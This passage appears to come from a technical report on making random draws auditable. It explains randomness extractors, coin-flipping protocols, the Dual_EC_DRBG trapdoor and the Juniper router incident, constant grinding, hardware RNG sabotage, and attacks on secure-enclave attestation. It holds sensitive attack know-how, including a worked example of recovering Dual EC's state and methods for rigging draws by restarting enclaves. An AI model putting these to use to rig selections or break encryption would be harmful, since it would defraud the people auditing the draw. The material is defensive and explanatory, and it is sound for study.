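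3. Build a source that picks a random sequence from S with probability 2/3 and a random sequence from outside S with probability 1/3.
4. The rule now gives that answer at least two-thirds of the time.
5. Any sequence in S is exactly twice as likely as any sequence outside it. Each toss, given all the others, therefore lands heads with a probability between 1/3 and 2/3, as the model requires.

For example, suppose the rule is to toss twice and check whether the results match. The source can make HH and TT each appear a third of the time, and HT and TH each a sixth. The first toss is then fair, but the second matches it two-thirds of the time.

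More tosses don't help, even though they provide plenty of min-entropy. The most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses has a probability of at most (2/3)^1000, so the tosses have at least 585 bits of min-entropy. By the leftover hash lemma, hashing them with an independent random seed could produce hundreds of nearly fair bits.

Beigi and colleagues show that the result changes if the adversary has dice instead of coins and only a limited choice of them. If every face has some chance of coming up, an adversary with any five six-sided dice can't prevent a fixed rule from extracting an almost fair bit, but one with six dice generally can. Limits help, for example, when every die gives a 1 as often as a 2, because the first 1 or 2 rolled then gives a fair bit however the adversary switches dice. A designer who knows exactly which distributions an adversary can produce can therefore correct some flaws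 with a fixed rule.

### Two independent sources

A second source can replace the extractor's seed, even if it is also flawed. According to Srinivasan and Zuckerman's *Computing with Very Weak Random Sources*, Vazirani responded to the impossibility result by using two independent sources of the same kind. Chor and Goldreich's *Unbiased Bits from Sources of Weak Randomness and Probabilistic Communication Complexity* (1986) extended the approach to any source in which no string is too probable, the condition that min-entropy measures.

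The simplest method, the inner product, multiplies the two sources bit by bit and outputs 0 if the result has an even number of 1s, or 1 if it has an odd number. If the sources give 1011 and 1101, the product is 1001, which has two 1s, so the output is 0. For independent n-bit sources with k1 and k2 bits of min-entropy, the probabilities of 0 and 1 differ by at most 2^((n − k1 − k2)/2).

Suppose two adversaries who can't communicate each make 1,000 tosses with the biased coins from the earlier example. Each source has at least 585 bits of min-entropy, so the extracted bit's probabilities of being 0 and 1 differ by at most 2^−85. With only one of these sources, no fixed rule could guarantee a difference smaller than one-third.

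The inner product works only if the two sources together have more than n bits of min-entropy, or more than half of their total length. According to *Explicit resilient functions matching Ajtai-Linial* (2015), the best construction before Chattopadhyay and Zuckerman's was Bourgain's, which still needed about 0.49n bits from each source. Chattopadhyay and Zuckerman reduced this to a constant times (log n)^74, and their work won the 2025 Gödel Prize for theoretical computer science. The question they settled had been open for almost three decades, according to SIGACT's *The 2025 Gödel Prize is awarded to* (2025).

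The result is theoretical. If the constant is 1 and the logarithm is to base 2, (log n)^74 is less than n only for sources longer than about 2^700 bits. The first version also produced only one bit, with an error that shrank slowly as the sources grew. *Improved Constructions of Two-Source Extractors* (2015) extracted more bits, but the error still shrank slowly. *Two Source Extractors for Asymptotically Optimal Entropy, and (Many) More* (Li, 2023) lowered the min-entropy requirement to a multiple of log n, the best possible apart from the constant. *Asymptotically Optimal Two Source Extractors for Arbitrary Constant Entropy Rate* (2026) achieves a tiny error and a long output from sources whose min-entropy is any fixed fraction of their length, such as 1%.

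A laboratory is unlikely to need these advances, because it can choose sources with much more min-entropy. Independence is harder to ensure. Two share prices respond to the same news, and two noise generators in one computer may share a power supply. If the second source copies the first, the inner product is a fixed function of one source, and the impossibility result applies again. Extraction can also fail if someone sees one source's value before influencing the other. A lottery result and a later Bitcoin block would normally be independent, but not if a miner who has seen the lottery result discards blocks that would select a program the miner doesn't want.

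### Combining contributions from people who may cheat

XORing several independent sources can reduce the bias considerably. If two coins each land heads two-thirds of the time, they match with probability 5/9, so the difference between the probabilities of the two outcomes falls from 1/3 to 1/9. Each further coin with the same bias divides this difference by three. If at least one coin is fair and independent of the rest, the result is fair, as in Tukey's two-coin example.

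As in a commit-reveal draw, XOR needs commitments to stop the last contributor from choosing the result, but commitments allow withholding. Ben-Or and Linial asked what a group can do without commitments, in a model they called collective coin flipping. *Fault-Tolerant Leader Election and Collective Coin-Flipping in the Full Information Model* (Dodis, 2006) surveys the results. In this model, all messages are public, everyone has unlimited computing power, and in each round the cheats see every honest message before sending their own. Cheats must always send something, so they cannot withhold.

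The group can limit a cheat's power by having everyone send a bit and taking the majority. A participant's influence is the chance that the result is still open after everybody else has chosen at random. With XOR, every participant has an influence of 100%. With majority voting among 101 participants, each has an influence of only about 8%, like a single coin in Cleve's majority protocol, so a lone cheat can raise the chance of the preferred result only from 50% to 54%.

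With n participants, the honest votes typically differ from an even split by an amount proportional to √n, so a majority vote can tolerate roughly √n cheats. Ten cheats among 101 participants get their preferred result about 85% of the time, but ten among 10,001 get it only about 54% of the time.

Small biases add up when a draw needs several bits. To pick a ten-bit number by majority vote, the group votes once for each bit. One cheat among 101 participants can raise the chance of a particular number from 0.1% to about 0.2%, and ten can raise it to about 20%.

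Other voting rules do better than a majority in very large groups, but Kahn, Kalai and Linial proved that under any reasonably balanced rule with one bit per person, somebody has an influence of at least a constant times (log n)/n. Ajtai and Linial showed that some rule can tolerate about n/(log n)² cheaters, and *Lower Bounds for Leader Election and Collective Coin Flipping, Revisited* (2025) notes that later researchers found an explicit version. Ignoring constants, this rule beats the majority's √n only in groups of more than 65,536. Chattopadhyay and Zuckerman's extractor first turns the two sources into a long string in which most bits are nearly fair and a few may depend on the others. It then applies a rule of this type, whose result those few bits can rarely change.

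Groups can also flip a coin over several rounds, usually by electing a leader who makes the flip. In a small example from Ben-Or and Linial, adapted here to five people, the first person picks one of the other four at random. The person picked names the first as leader with probability 1/5, and otherwise names one of the remaining three at random. A lone cheat can't raise their chance of becoming leader above 1/5, but two allies in the right positions can elect one of themselves. More elaborate methods tolerate any fixed share of cheats below one half. If half the participants cheat, no method can stop them from forcing the result of a coin flip.

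A theorem by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Linial, which Dodis also reports, applies to draws with many outcomes. If an outcome has probability p when everyone is honest, some group of b cheats among n participants can raise it to at least p^(1 − b/n). In a fair draw among 1,000 programs, some 10% of the participants can therefore raise a favoured program's chance from 0.1% to at least about 0.2%, and some third of them can raise it to at least 1%, whatever procedure the draw uses. A laboratory can limit cheats more than this because it has tools that the theorem's model excludes, such as commitments and an outside beacon.

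### What hashing everything assumes

Most procedures in use skip these constructions and hash all the inputs together with a standard function such as SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit output. Many hardware generators also hash their raw noise before releasing it.

SHA-256 is a fixed function, so there must be some sources with high min-entropy for which its output isn't fair. People who rely on it assume that their source's flaws are unrelated to how SHA-256 works, so that it acts like a function picked at random without knowledge of the source. On that assumption, an input with 80 bits of min-entropy gives every candidate in a list of 1,000 almost exactly the same chance. The assumption seems reasonable for lottery balls or electronic noise, though nobody has proved it. Hashing can't make up for a lack of min-entropy, because an input with only 64 possible values has at most 64 possible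 hashes.

The assumption fails when someone who can compute SHA-256 also controls part of the input. Suppose five organizations publish 256-bit numbers and the laboratory adds its own number last. The laboratory can try random values until the hash selects its favourite. Its number still has about 246 bits of min-entropy, because about one in every 1,000 possible values selects the favourite. An auditor who measured only min-entropy would consider it an excellent source.

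Using a longer hash or several hash functions in a row doesn't help, because the laboratory can compute those too. An extractor whose seed appears after the last contribution would stop the search. But if that seed is uniform, public and unknown until then, it is already the outside random value the draw needs.

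## Dual_EC_DRBG and trapdoors in random number standards

Extracting a good seed does not help if the pseudorandom generator that expands it has a hidden weakness. Tipton's lottery program left a suspicious file and a set of trigger dates for investigators to find. A generator can instead have a trapdoor, a secret number that lets anyone who knows it predict the output, and the code can look perfectly normal. The best-known example is Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC for short, which NIST standardized in 2006. (DRBG stands for deterministic random bit generator, another name for a pseudorandom generator.)

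### Two points and a hidden number

Dual EC keeps a secret number s, its state, and uses two public points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. As with the elliptic-curve VRF, sQ means s copies of Q added together. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, describe the 256-bit version, which repeats three steps:

1. It computes sQ and takes the x-coordinate, the first of the two numbers that locate a point.
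2. It drops the first 16 bits of that number and outputs the other 240, or 30 bytes.
3. It computes sP, and the x-coordinate of that point becomes the new state.

On this curve, P is always some multiple of Q, so there is a number d for which P = dQ. Someone who knows d and sees the output can find the next state as follows:

1. They try all 65,536 possible values of the 16 missing bits.
2. For each value, they solve the curve's equation for the other coordinate. About half the values have no solution, which leaves roughly 32,000 points. One of these has the same x-coordinate as sQ.
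3. They multiply each point by d. For the right one, d × sQ equals s × dQ, which is sP, and its x-coordinate is the next state.
4. They work out what each candidate state would output next and keep the one that matches the generator's real output.

As a small example, suppose the "points" are ordinary numbers and only their remainders after division by 101 count. If Q is 3 and d is 44, then P is 44 × 3 = 132, which leaves a remainder of 31. If the state is 7, the output point is 7 × 3 = 21, and the generator publishes only the last digit, 1. The next state is 7 × 31 = 217, which leaves 15. An attacker who sees the 1 tries 1, 11, 21 and so on up to 91, multiplying each by 44. For 21, this gives 924, which leaves 15, the correct state. That state's output point is 45, so the generator publishes a 5 next. None of the other nine candidates would have led to a 5, so the attacker can rule them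 out.

A designer could plant this trapdoor by picking a secret number e, publishing Q = eP and calculating d from e. Nobody else can feasibly find d, because that would mean solving the problem that protects a VRF's secret key. Nor can anyone tell by examining Q whether the designer knows d, because every possible Q has a matching d and, if the designer picks e at random, Q is just as random as an honestly chosen point.

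Dual EC's output has a small bias, whether or not anyone knows d. Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues measured this bias in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, using two million blocks of output and two million random blocks. They concluded that an observer would probably need to see tens or hundreds of thousands of connections to distinguish Dual EC's output from random data.

### How it became a standard

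The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, designed Dual EC. NIST has acknowledged that the NSA's designers provided P and Q.

In October 2004, while the standard was still a draft, NIST's John Kelsey asked Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. That private key is the secret an attacker would need. Johnson added that the NSA had blocked the idea of generating Q in a way that would have avoided this, and that he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. In 2014, the year he presented this history to a NIST advisory committee, Kelsey wrote that he had not seen why this was significant.

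The United States also brought Dual EC into an international standard. When the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) circulated a draft on random number generation in 2003, 19 of the 24 countries that voted approved it. The United States objected to the whole document and supplied a 153-page replacement that included Dual EC with the same points. In 2005, ISO adopted a standard that included Dual EC.

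By then several people had noticed the possible trapdoor, and Kelsey says that Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported it to a US standards committee that year. The NSA replied that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and that other users could reasonably generate their own. NIST added instructions for doing so but advised against it, and under its rules products that used other points could not get government certification.

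The trapdoor became widely known in August 2007, when Dan Shumow and Ferguson gave a short talk at a cryptography conference, *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*. They had replaced Q with a point whose secret they knew, and in every experiment 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state. They said they were not accusing NIST of planting a back door and didn't know whether the designer had the secret. They suggested dropping about half the bits of each output or generating a new random Q for each copy of the generator. NIST kept the standard, saying it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers or ever would.

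In September 2013 the New York Times reported, using documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that classified NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz et al., 2018) notes that the article did not name Dual EC but described a 2006 NIST standard with a flaw found by two Microsoft cryptographers. NIST withdrew its recommendation of Dual EC that month. The security company RSA had made Dual EC the default in its BSAFE software library. *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013) reports that RSA warned developers on September 19 not to use that default. In December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in the deal that made Dual EC the default.

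### What is known and what people infer

The emails and NIST's account show that the NSA supplied the points and blocked a safer way of generating Q. Experiments show that the trapdoor works in practice. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen were among the researchers who put new points with a known d into four software libraries used for secure web connections. A cluster of 16 processors took under three seconds to break a connection made with the C version of BSAFE. The Java version revealed only 28 bytes of the relevant output, so the attacker had to guess 32 bits instead of 16, which took up to 64 minutes.

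Nobody has published d, and the claims that the NSA kept it and used it are inferences. *Applications of Certified Randomness* (2025) and Dahiya and colleagues both treat the deliberate back door as confirmed, which is a slightly stronger claim than the original newspaper report made.

Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, said in 2014 that the agency wanted Dual EC in the standard for its own use and expected nobody else to choose something so ugly and slow. This innocent explanation is hard to reconcile with the reported payment to RSA, and it doesn't explain why the NSA would stop Johnson from discussing a safer Q. The evidence for a deliberate trapdoor is strong, though mostly circumstantial. Even in 2007, users had good reason to avoid Dual EC, because the NSA could not prove that it hadn't kept d.

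### Replacing someone else's trapdoor

Juniper Networks used Dual EC in its NetScreen routers, which many organizations relied on to encrypt traffic between sites. In 2013 Juniper said its customers were safe because it had generated its own Q and because it fed Dual EC's output into a second generator, X9.31, so that attackers never saw the raw output.

Checkoway and colleagues reverse-engineered the router software and found that the second generator, X9.31, never ran. In the version released in 2008, the main routine set a counter to 0, called Dual EC for a new seed, and then was supposed to run X9.31 in a loop until the counter passed 31. But the routine that called Dual EC used the same counter and left it at 32, so the software skipped the loop. That routine also left Dual EC's raw output where the rest of the software looked for the finished random numbers.

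Two other changes in the same release made an attack much easier. When a router sets up an encrypted connection, it sends one random number openly and uses others to make secret keys. Juniper lengthened the open number from 20 bytes to 32. An attacker needs about 26 bytes, so the attack would have been infeasible at the old length. The routers also began preparing open numbers in advance, and usually generated them before the secret ones. Because an attacker can predict only later outputs, this order often made it possible to decrypt a connection from a recording of that connection alone.

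Anyone who knew the d for Juniper's Q could therefore have decrypted some of its customers' traffic from 2008. Juniper has never explained how it generated Q, and it is not known whether anyone had that d.

In 2012 an intruder altered Juniper's source code, changing only Q and the expected answer in a self-test in the generator's code. This let anyone who knew the new d read the traffic and shut out anyone who might have known the old one. Juniper distributed the intruder's Q in official releases until December 2015, when it announced that it had found unauthorized code. Juniper first restored its own Q, and committed to removing Dual EC only after the press covered the researchers' findings.

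To confirm that the attack worked, Checkoway and colleagues bought a Juniper router, installed their own Q and decrypted three kinds of connection. One kind also required a password shared by the two ends, which the researchers already knew but a real attacker would have had to guess.

Testing could not have revealed the new Q, because to anyone without d the output looked just like that of earlier versions. Reviewers had a better chance of finding the bug, but a government-accredited laboratory certified the software without noticing that X9.31 never ran. Several experienced researchers also missed the bug, even though they knew the routine probably contained one, until another researcher, Willem Pinckaers, pointed out the shared counter.

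### Grinding the constants

A designer can try to reassure users by publishing how the constants in a standard were generated. The rules for choosing primes in a common digital signature standard suggest publishing the seed that produced each prime, but *A kilobit hidden SNFS discrete logarithm computation* (2016) notes that people seldom do. Even if the seed is published, the designer could have tried many seeds and kept one that produced constants with a property they wanted.

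*How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2015) examined how far such a search could go for elliptic curves. Suppose a fraction ε of the curves that pass all public security checks have a weakness known only to the designer. *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (2016) notes that a designer who can choose among N curves then finds a weak one with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^N, as in seed grinding.

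Bernstein and colleagues used a visible pattern to stand in for a secret weakness, since they had none to plant. They began with curves whose constants come from hashing an unexplained seed, as NIST's do. They searched for a constant beginning with BADA55EC in hexadecimal, which has odds of 1 in 2^32, or about one in 4.3 billion. The curve also had to pass strict public security checks. A cluster of 41 graphics processors found such a 256-bit curve within seven hours, which is enough time for about 2^47 hashes.

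Brainpool, a German group, had tried to avoid unexplained seeds by taking its seeds from the digits of well-known numbers such as e, which cryptographers call "nothing-up-my-sleeve" numbers. But a designer can still choose which number to use and how to use it. Bernstein and colleagues allowed 17 familiar constants and their reciprocals, ten versions of a standard hash function, about two places to start reading the digits, and either rounding or truncating the last digit. These options alone give about 1,000 combinations. Other decisions, such as seed length and how to change the seed after a failed attempt, brought the total they tested to about 2^20, or just over a million. They estimated that varying the prime and the curve's form would give more than 2^30.

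This time they wanted BADA55 to appear anywhere in one constant, which has a probability of about 1 in 2^17. A million recipes should give about eight such curves, and they published two. One starts from cos(1) and the other from e, and each comes with a short program whose choices all look sensible. Publishing two curves with the same pattern was also evidence that they had picked the pattern in advance, because with only one they could have searched a few ordinary curves for an amusing word.

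According to the paper's abstract, an attacker could target a one-in-a-million weakness. Perrin (2014), in *BADA55 elliptic curves*, pointed out that the curve starting from cos(1) demonstrates only a 1-in-2^17 weakness. The claim is still reasonable, because a million or so tries would find a one-in-a-million weakness about 65% of the time. For a stricter procedure that Microsoft had used, Bernstein and colleagues counted hundreds of thousands of plausible variations.

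This shows that a simple, repeatable recipe leaves much more freedom than readers tend to imagine, though it doesn't show that anyone rigged a real standard. Readers may not even repeat the recipe. When Bernstein and colleagues ran Brainpool's published procedure, they found that it produced none of Brainpool's standard curves below 512 bits. A procedure that did produce them appeared a few years after the original standard, but the researchers could find no earlier mention of the discrepancy.

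A standards body could prevent most of this grinding by publishing the complete recipe first and then taking the seed from a later beacon value. The recipe would also need a rule for curves that fail the security checks, such as adding one to the seed and trying again.

### When an interested party supplies the generator

An auditor can rerun a draw and get the same winner even if somebody knew that winner in advance. Suppose a laboratory seeds Dual EC with a secret number in January and runs a draw every day for a year. For each draw, it uses 32 bytes from the generator to select one of 1,000 programs, and it publishes the bytes. An employee who knows the trapdoor value d can use Monday's bytes to compute Tuesday's and put a favourite in the winning position before Tuesday's list is final. When the laboratory reveals the seed in December, the auditor reruns every draw and gets the same winners.

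A fresh outside seed for each draw, published after the list is final, removes this danger. Draws that depend on secrets, such as the commit-reveal draw in which the auditor reveals last, remain exposed. If the laboratory knows a trapdoor in the auditor's generator and has seen an earlier output in the opening messages of an ordinary encrypted connection, it can compute the auditor's secret number and pick the winner. The commitment does not prevent this, because the laboratory can compute the number without breaking it. The auditor should therefore choose its own software or roll dice for the secret.

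Checkoway and colleagues suggest hashing a generator's output before making any of it public, which would have blocked the attack on Juniper's routers. It's also safer to choose a generator with no unexplained constants, such as HMAC-DRBG, which repeatedly applies a hash function and has no equivalent of P and Q. *Verified Correctness and Security of mbedTLS HMAC-DRBG* (2017) gives a machine-checked proof for one implementation. A proof of this kind could have caught a mistake like Juniper's, where the code did not run the generator its designers intended. But such a proof, like the certification of Tipton's lottery software, does not show which program the operator ran.

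## Hardware entropy and secure enclaves

Certain processors can sign a statement that identifies the software they have loaded, which gives some evidence about which program ran. Most modern processors also contain a source of physical noise, so a single machine could generate a seed and sign a record of the program that used it. Outsiders then have to trust the machine, which usually belongs to the laboratory whose draw they want to check.

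### From electrical noise to a random number

Intel has built a random number generator into its processors since the Ivy Bridge design, which went into production in late 2011. The noise comes from a small circuit with two stable states, one for 0 and one for 1. The chip repeatedly sets the circuit halfway between them, and thermal noise tips it one way or the other. An outline by Intel gives the stages that follow:

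1. A health test checks the quality of the raw bits while the processor runs.
2. A conditioning step uses the cipher AES to condense the raw bits into fewer, nearly uniform ones.
3. A pseudorandom generator, also built from AES, expands these into a long stream.

A separate self-test checks that the circuits themselves work.

Programs get random numbers through two instructions. RDRAND returns output from the pseudorandom generator, and RDSEED returns conditioned noise. Intel's *Digital Random Number Generator Software Implementation Guide* recommends RDRAND for making cryptographic keys and RDSEED for seeding software generators. Either instruction can fail, for instance if programs request numbers too quickly. Electronic Design's *Understanding Intel's Ivy Bridge Random Number Generator* explains that RDRAND then returns 0 and clears the flag that signals success. A program that ignores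 the flag will treat the 0 as a random number.

NIST's rules for such generators come in three parts. SP 800-90A, which once included Dual EC, covers pseudorandom generators. *Recommendation for the Entropy Sources Used for Random Bit Generation* (SP 800-90B; Sonmez, Barker and colleagues, 2018) covers the sources of noise. SP 800-90C (Barker, Kelsey and colleagues, 2025), the last part completed, specifies four ways to combine entropy sources with pseudorandom generators.

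To have a noise source validated, its maker must describe how it works, justify the claim that it is unpredictable and estimate its entropy, according to slides by NIST's Kelsey on a draft of SP 800-90B. Testers then make their own estimate from the raw noise. The source also needs health tests that keep running after it leaves the factory. One simple test checks for long runs of identical samples, which suggest that the source has stuck. If a source gives independent samples with at least one bit of min-entropy each, the probability of 21 identical samples in a row is at most 2^−20, or about one in a million. However, the test can't detect a source that somebody has made predictable.

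### Why outsiders can't recognize a good chip

A manufacturer, like a dishonest beacon operator, could replace the noise with an encrypted counter. If the manufacturer used AES, any practical test that could tell the outputs from noise would expose a weakness in that cipher, which cryptographers have studied for over 25 years.

One difference in theory is that encrypting a counter with AES never produces the same 128-bit block twice until the counter starts again, whereas random blocks begin to repeat after roughly 2^64 of them. But a processor producing 500 megabytes a second would take more than 18,000 years to output that many.

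*Applications of Certified Randomness* describes an even simpler fraud, in which an attacker replaces a random number generator with a memory stick of bits that an honest source generated earlier. The bits are random and would pass any statistical test, but the attacker has a copy. The chip's own health tests don't help either, because a dishonest manufacturer could make them always report success.

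Opening a chip to inspect it may not reveal sabotage. Becker (2013) showed how someone could sabotage a chip by changing only its dopants, the impurities that control how each transistor conducts electricity. In one example, an inverter, which normally turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0, always outputs a 1. The metal wiring and the other layers that an inspector would photograph stay the same.

Becker and his co-authors applied this method to Intel's published generator design. By fixing some of the generator's internal bits, they could reduce the security of its output from 128 bits to any lower level they chose. At 32 bits, an attacker who knew the fixed bits would have about 4.3 billion possibilities to try, which a computer can do quickly. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Stealthy Hardware Trojan that Can Affect Intel Ivy Bridge Processors* quotes the researchers' claim that the altered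 generator still passed Intel's self-test and NIST's statistical tests.

In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014) don't suggest that anyone has altered a real Intel chip, and they noted that nobody had yet reported a malicious hardware change of any kind in practice. Intel had commissioned a review by the company Cryptography Research, which called the design very conservative, but a design review can't show that the machine in front of the auditor follows the design.

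### AMD's zeros and the practice of mixing

Accidental flaws are easier to find than deliberate ones because they tend to leave visible patterns. In October 2025, AMD confirmed that the RDSEED instruction on its Zen 5 processors could return 0 too often while the flag signalled success. The fault affected the 16-bit and 32-bit forms of the instruction but not the 64-bit form. The fault became public through the Linux kernel's mailing list rather than AMD's process for reporting security problems.

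An operator who noticed the fault could improve a favourite's chances in a draw by making it candidate 0. If one RDSEED call in ten wrongly returned 0 and the rule took the remainder after division by 1,000, candidate 0 would win about 10% of the time instead of 0.1%. AMD advised programmers to use the 64-bit form, turn RDSEED off, or treat a 0 as a failure and try again. It released fixes between late October and the end of 2025, although some computers depended on their manufacturers to pass them on.

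The usual protection against a bad source is to mix it with others. Linux combines hardware random numbers with the timing of keyboard, mouse, disk and device activity. *RDRAND and RDSEED*, from the documentation of the cryptographic library Crypto++, suggests that programmers worried about tampering XOR the instructions' output with that of another generator, which helps as long as the two are independent.

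Independence is hard to guarantee when a suspect processor mixes the numbers. The processor also has access to the other generator's number, so a malicious design could in principle return a value that produces the result its designer wants, as the last participant in a draw without commitments could. This would take a much more elaborate alteration than Becker's. Getting the other number from a different machine and mixing the two numbers on a third makes the attack even harder.

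Mixing random numbers from different sources protects a laboratory from its chip supplier, but an auditor must still trust the laboratory to publish the mixed number and not another.

### What an attestation proves

A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on it. As Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains, an enclave can keep a cloud company from seeing what its customers compute, and can also produce a signed attestation that it ran the code the customer wanted. The details differ between manufacturers, but a draw in an enclave could work broadly like this:

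1. The auditor reviews the draw program, compiles it and publishes its hash.
2. The auditor sends the laboratory a fresh random number, called a nonce, so that the laboratory can't pass off an old report as new.
3. The laboratory loads the program into the enclave. The hardware hashes the code as it loads and stores the hash, called the measurement, where the program can't change it.
4. The program reads a seed from the hardware generator, draws a winner and hashes the winner, the candidate list and the nonce together.
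5. The hardware signs a report that contains this hash and the measurement, using a private key that the laboratory can't read.
6. The auditor checks the signature, then checks a certificate in which the manufacturer confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
7. The auditor compares the measurement with the hash from step 1.

This would have exposed Tipton's file, because a program containing it would have had a different measurement. But the auditor must be able to compile the source code into exactly the same file as the laboratory did, since even a different compiler version can change the hash.

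An attestation can also cover a draw whose entries stay secret. If the laboratory won't publish its 999 losing programs, the enclave can check them against the published hashes and draw the winner without revealing them to anyone. A zero-knowledge proof can replace the attestation and requires no trust in a chip manufacturer, but it usually takes far more computation.

The enclave's report covers only the program and its result. If the approved program has a bug, the enclave will still run it and sign the outcome.

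### Restarting the enclave

The most important limit is that a valid report shows where a number came from but not how many others the laboratory threw away. The laboratory can run the approved program repeatedly, restarting the enclave each time, until the program picks its favourite. It can then send the auditor that genuine report and delete the rest. If the favourite has a 1 in 1,000 chance in each run, the laboratory has a 63% chance of getting such a report within 1,000 runs.

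The nonce doesn't prevent this, because every run can use the same one. The program can't detect a reused nonce from memory alone, because an enclave's memory is lost when it shuts down. The program could save a record of the draw to disk, encrypted so that the laboratory can't alter it, but the laboratory controls the disk and can restore a copy from before the draw.

A deadline helps only a little, because many machines can make tries at once. If a restart takes one second and the auditor allows ten seconds, one machine gets about ten tries, but 100 machines get about 1,000.

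A hardware counter that can only go up offers better protection. The program raises the counter before it draws, so the laboratory can't see the winner and then cut the power before the draw is counted. The report includes the new value. If the counter stood at 41 when the auditor last checked, the only acceptable report is number 42. A laboratory that discards number 42 and sends number 43 reveals that a draw is missing. The auditor also has to name the machine in advance, since a laboratory with 1,000 machines could otherwise draw on each of them and choose which result to report.

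Alternatively, the enclave can choose a secret and commit to it before an outside random value appears, then hash the two together to produce the seed. Restarting the enclave is then useless as long as the laboratory has registered only one commitment and the program accepts only the outside value specified in the rule. An independent log can enforce this, as the servers do in Karamuk and colleagues' one-draw rule.

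Both methods let the laboratory see the winner and then report a breakdown. The enclave can hide the winner from the laboratory by encrypting the result so that only the auditor can read it. The laboratory could still block the message or run the program 1,000 times, but it wouldn't know which result to keep. The auditor would then learn the winner first, so it would need to have no stake in the outcome, as in a commit-reveal draw where the auditor reveals last.

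If the seed comes entirely from a public beacon and the candidate list is public, the laboratory doesn't need an enclave, because anyone can recompute the winner.

### Attacks on the memory

All these arrangements assume that nobody can extract the signing key. In 2025, researchers published three attacks that extract such a key or otherwise bypass an enclave's protection. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and its memory.

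| Attack | Enclaves affected | Reported cost or effort |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | About $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | Under $50 |
| TEE.fail | Current Intel, AMD and Nvidia protections, with DDR5 memory | About three minutes, plus control of the operating system |

These systems encrypt enclave memory, but the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Keysight (2025) explains that the WireTap team used this regularity to recover the key that signs attestation reports. With that key, they could forge reports indistinguishable from real ones. The researchers, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), say this lets an attacker "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" while running code without the enclave's protection.

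Battering RAM also interferes with the memory. KU Leuven, where some of the researchers work, says the team extracted sensitive information with a module that cost less than €50. The module can also replay old encrypted memory contents. If a draw program counted its runs in ordinary enclave memory, an attacker might therefore be able to restore an earlier count, so the counter should be kept elsewhere.

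TEE.fail also shows that work run on a graphics processor outside any enclave can still pass Nvidia's attestation. AI laboratories run most of their models on such processors, so the result matters for proposals to attest which model produced an answer.

Intel replied that the WireTap and Battering RAM teams both assumed an attacker with direct physical access to the hardware. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation because physical attacks are outside the scope of its protection.

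This answer is reasonable for a bank that rents computers from a large cloud company, whose guards and cameras make it hard for a stranger to open a server. It doesn't suit a draw, because the laboratory is the suspect and may own the building. With a stolen key, the laboratory could skip grinding, pick the result it wanted, and sign a false report that the approved program had drawn it.

The WireTap researchers suggested several defences, SecurityWeek reported, including memory encryption that produces different ciphertext each time it encrypts the same data. Until such hardware is common, the enclave should be in a data centre that the laboratory can't enter. The auditor should also accept only reports signed with that machine's key, because otherwise a key stolen from another chip of the same kind could be used to sign a false report.

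### Certified randomness from a quantum computer

A quantum computer can give a remote user some evidence that its numbers are fresh, even if the user doesn't trust the company that runs it. Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues (2025), in *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor*, did this using only an internet connection to a 56-qubit machine made by Quantinuum. CURBy's Bell test also certifies its numbers, but only for people who trust the arrangement of the two stations.

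The user sends the quantum computer a random circuit, which is a list of operations on its qubits. The computer carries out the operations, measures the qubits and returns a string of 56 bits. Nobody can store the right answers on a memory stick in advance, because they depend on a circuit that the user has only just chosen.

The client can check the answers because each circuit makes some strings more likely than others. Suppose a circuit on two qubits gives the four possible strings probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. A machine that runs the circuit returns strings with an average probability of 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.15² + 0.05², or 0.365. A machine that guesses gets an average of 0.25. The client scores the machine by multiplying the average probability by the number of possible strings and subtracting 1, so guessing scores 0 and running this circuit scores 0.46. For large random circuits,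 a perfect machine scores about 1.

An ordinary supercomputer could also score well by simulating the circuit, but it would be too slow. Frontier, the most powerful at the time, needed about 100 seconds per circuit, but the client required an average response time of at most 2.2 seconds. An attacker with four Frontiers could do roughly 9% of the necessary work in that time and would score about 0.09, below the 0.3 the client required.

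The quantum computer returned 30,010 valid strings in an average of 2.15 seconds each. Liu and colleagues checked 1,522 of them on four supercomputers and got a score of 0.32. They calculated from this score that at least 1,297 of the strings must have come from a quantum computer, even if an attacker with four supercomputers like Frontier and a perfect quantum computer had faked as many as possible. Those strings supply 71,313 bits of min-entropy, with an allowed error of one in a million.

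The guarantee depends on several assumptions. Liu and colleagues considered only attackers who mix genuine quantum results with simulations, using the best simulation methods then known. Against an attacker with six Frontier supercomputers, the same data would certify almost no randomness. But the assumptions need to hold only during the experiment. A faster simulator invented later couldn't make the old bits predictable, because the quantum computer never stored a secret from which anyone could calculate them.

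The method is slow and needs a lot of computing. It produced about one bit per second, compared with 512 bits a minute from NIST's beacon, and used about 18 hours of quantum computing. Checking the 1,522 strings took the equivalent of about 42 hours on the entire Frontier supercomputer. The researchers said that the low rate and the number of assumptions limited the method's immediate use.

A follow-up, *Certified randomness amplification by dynamically probing remote random quantum states* (November 2025), left much less time for cheating. Liu, Niroula and colleagues sent the circuit to a newer Quantinuum machine one layer at a time and held back the last instruction, which specifies how to measure the qubits, until the machine was ready for it. The answer came back an average of 30 milliseconds later, and the score rose to 0.586.

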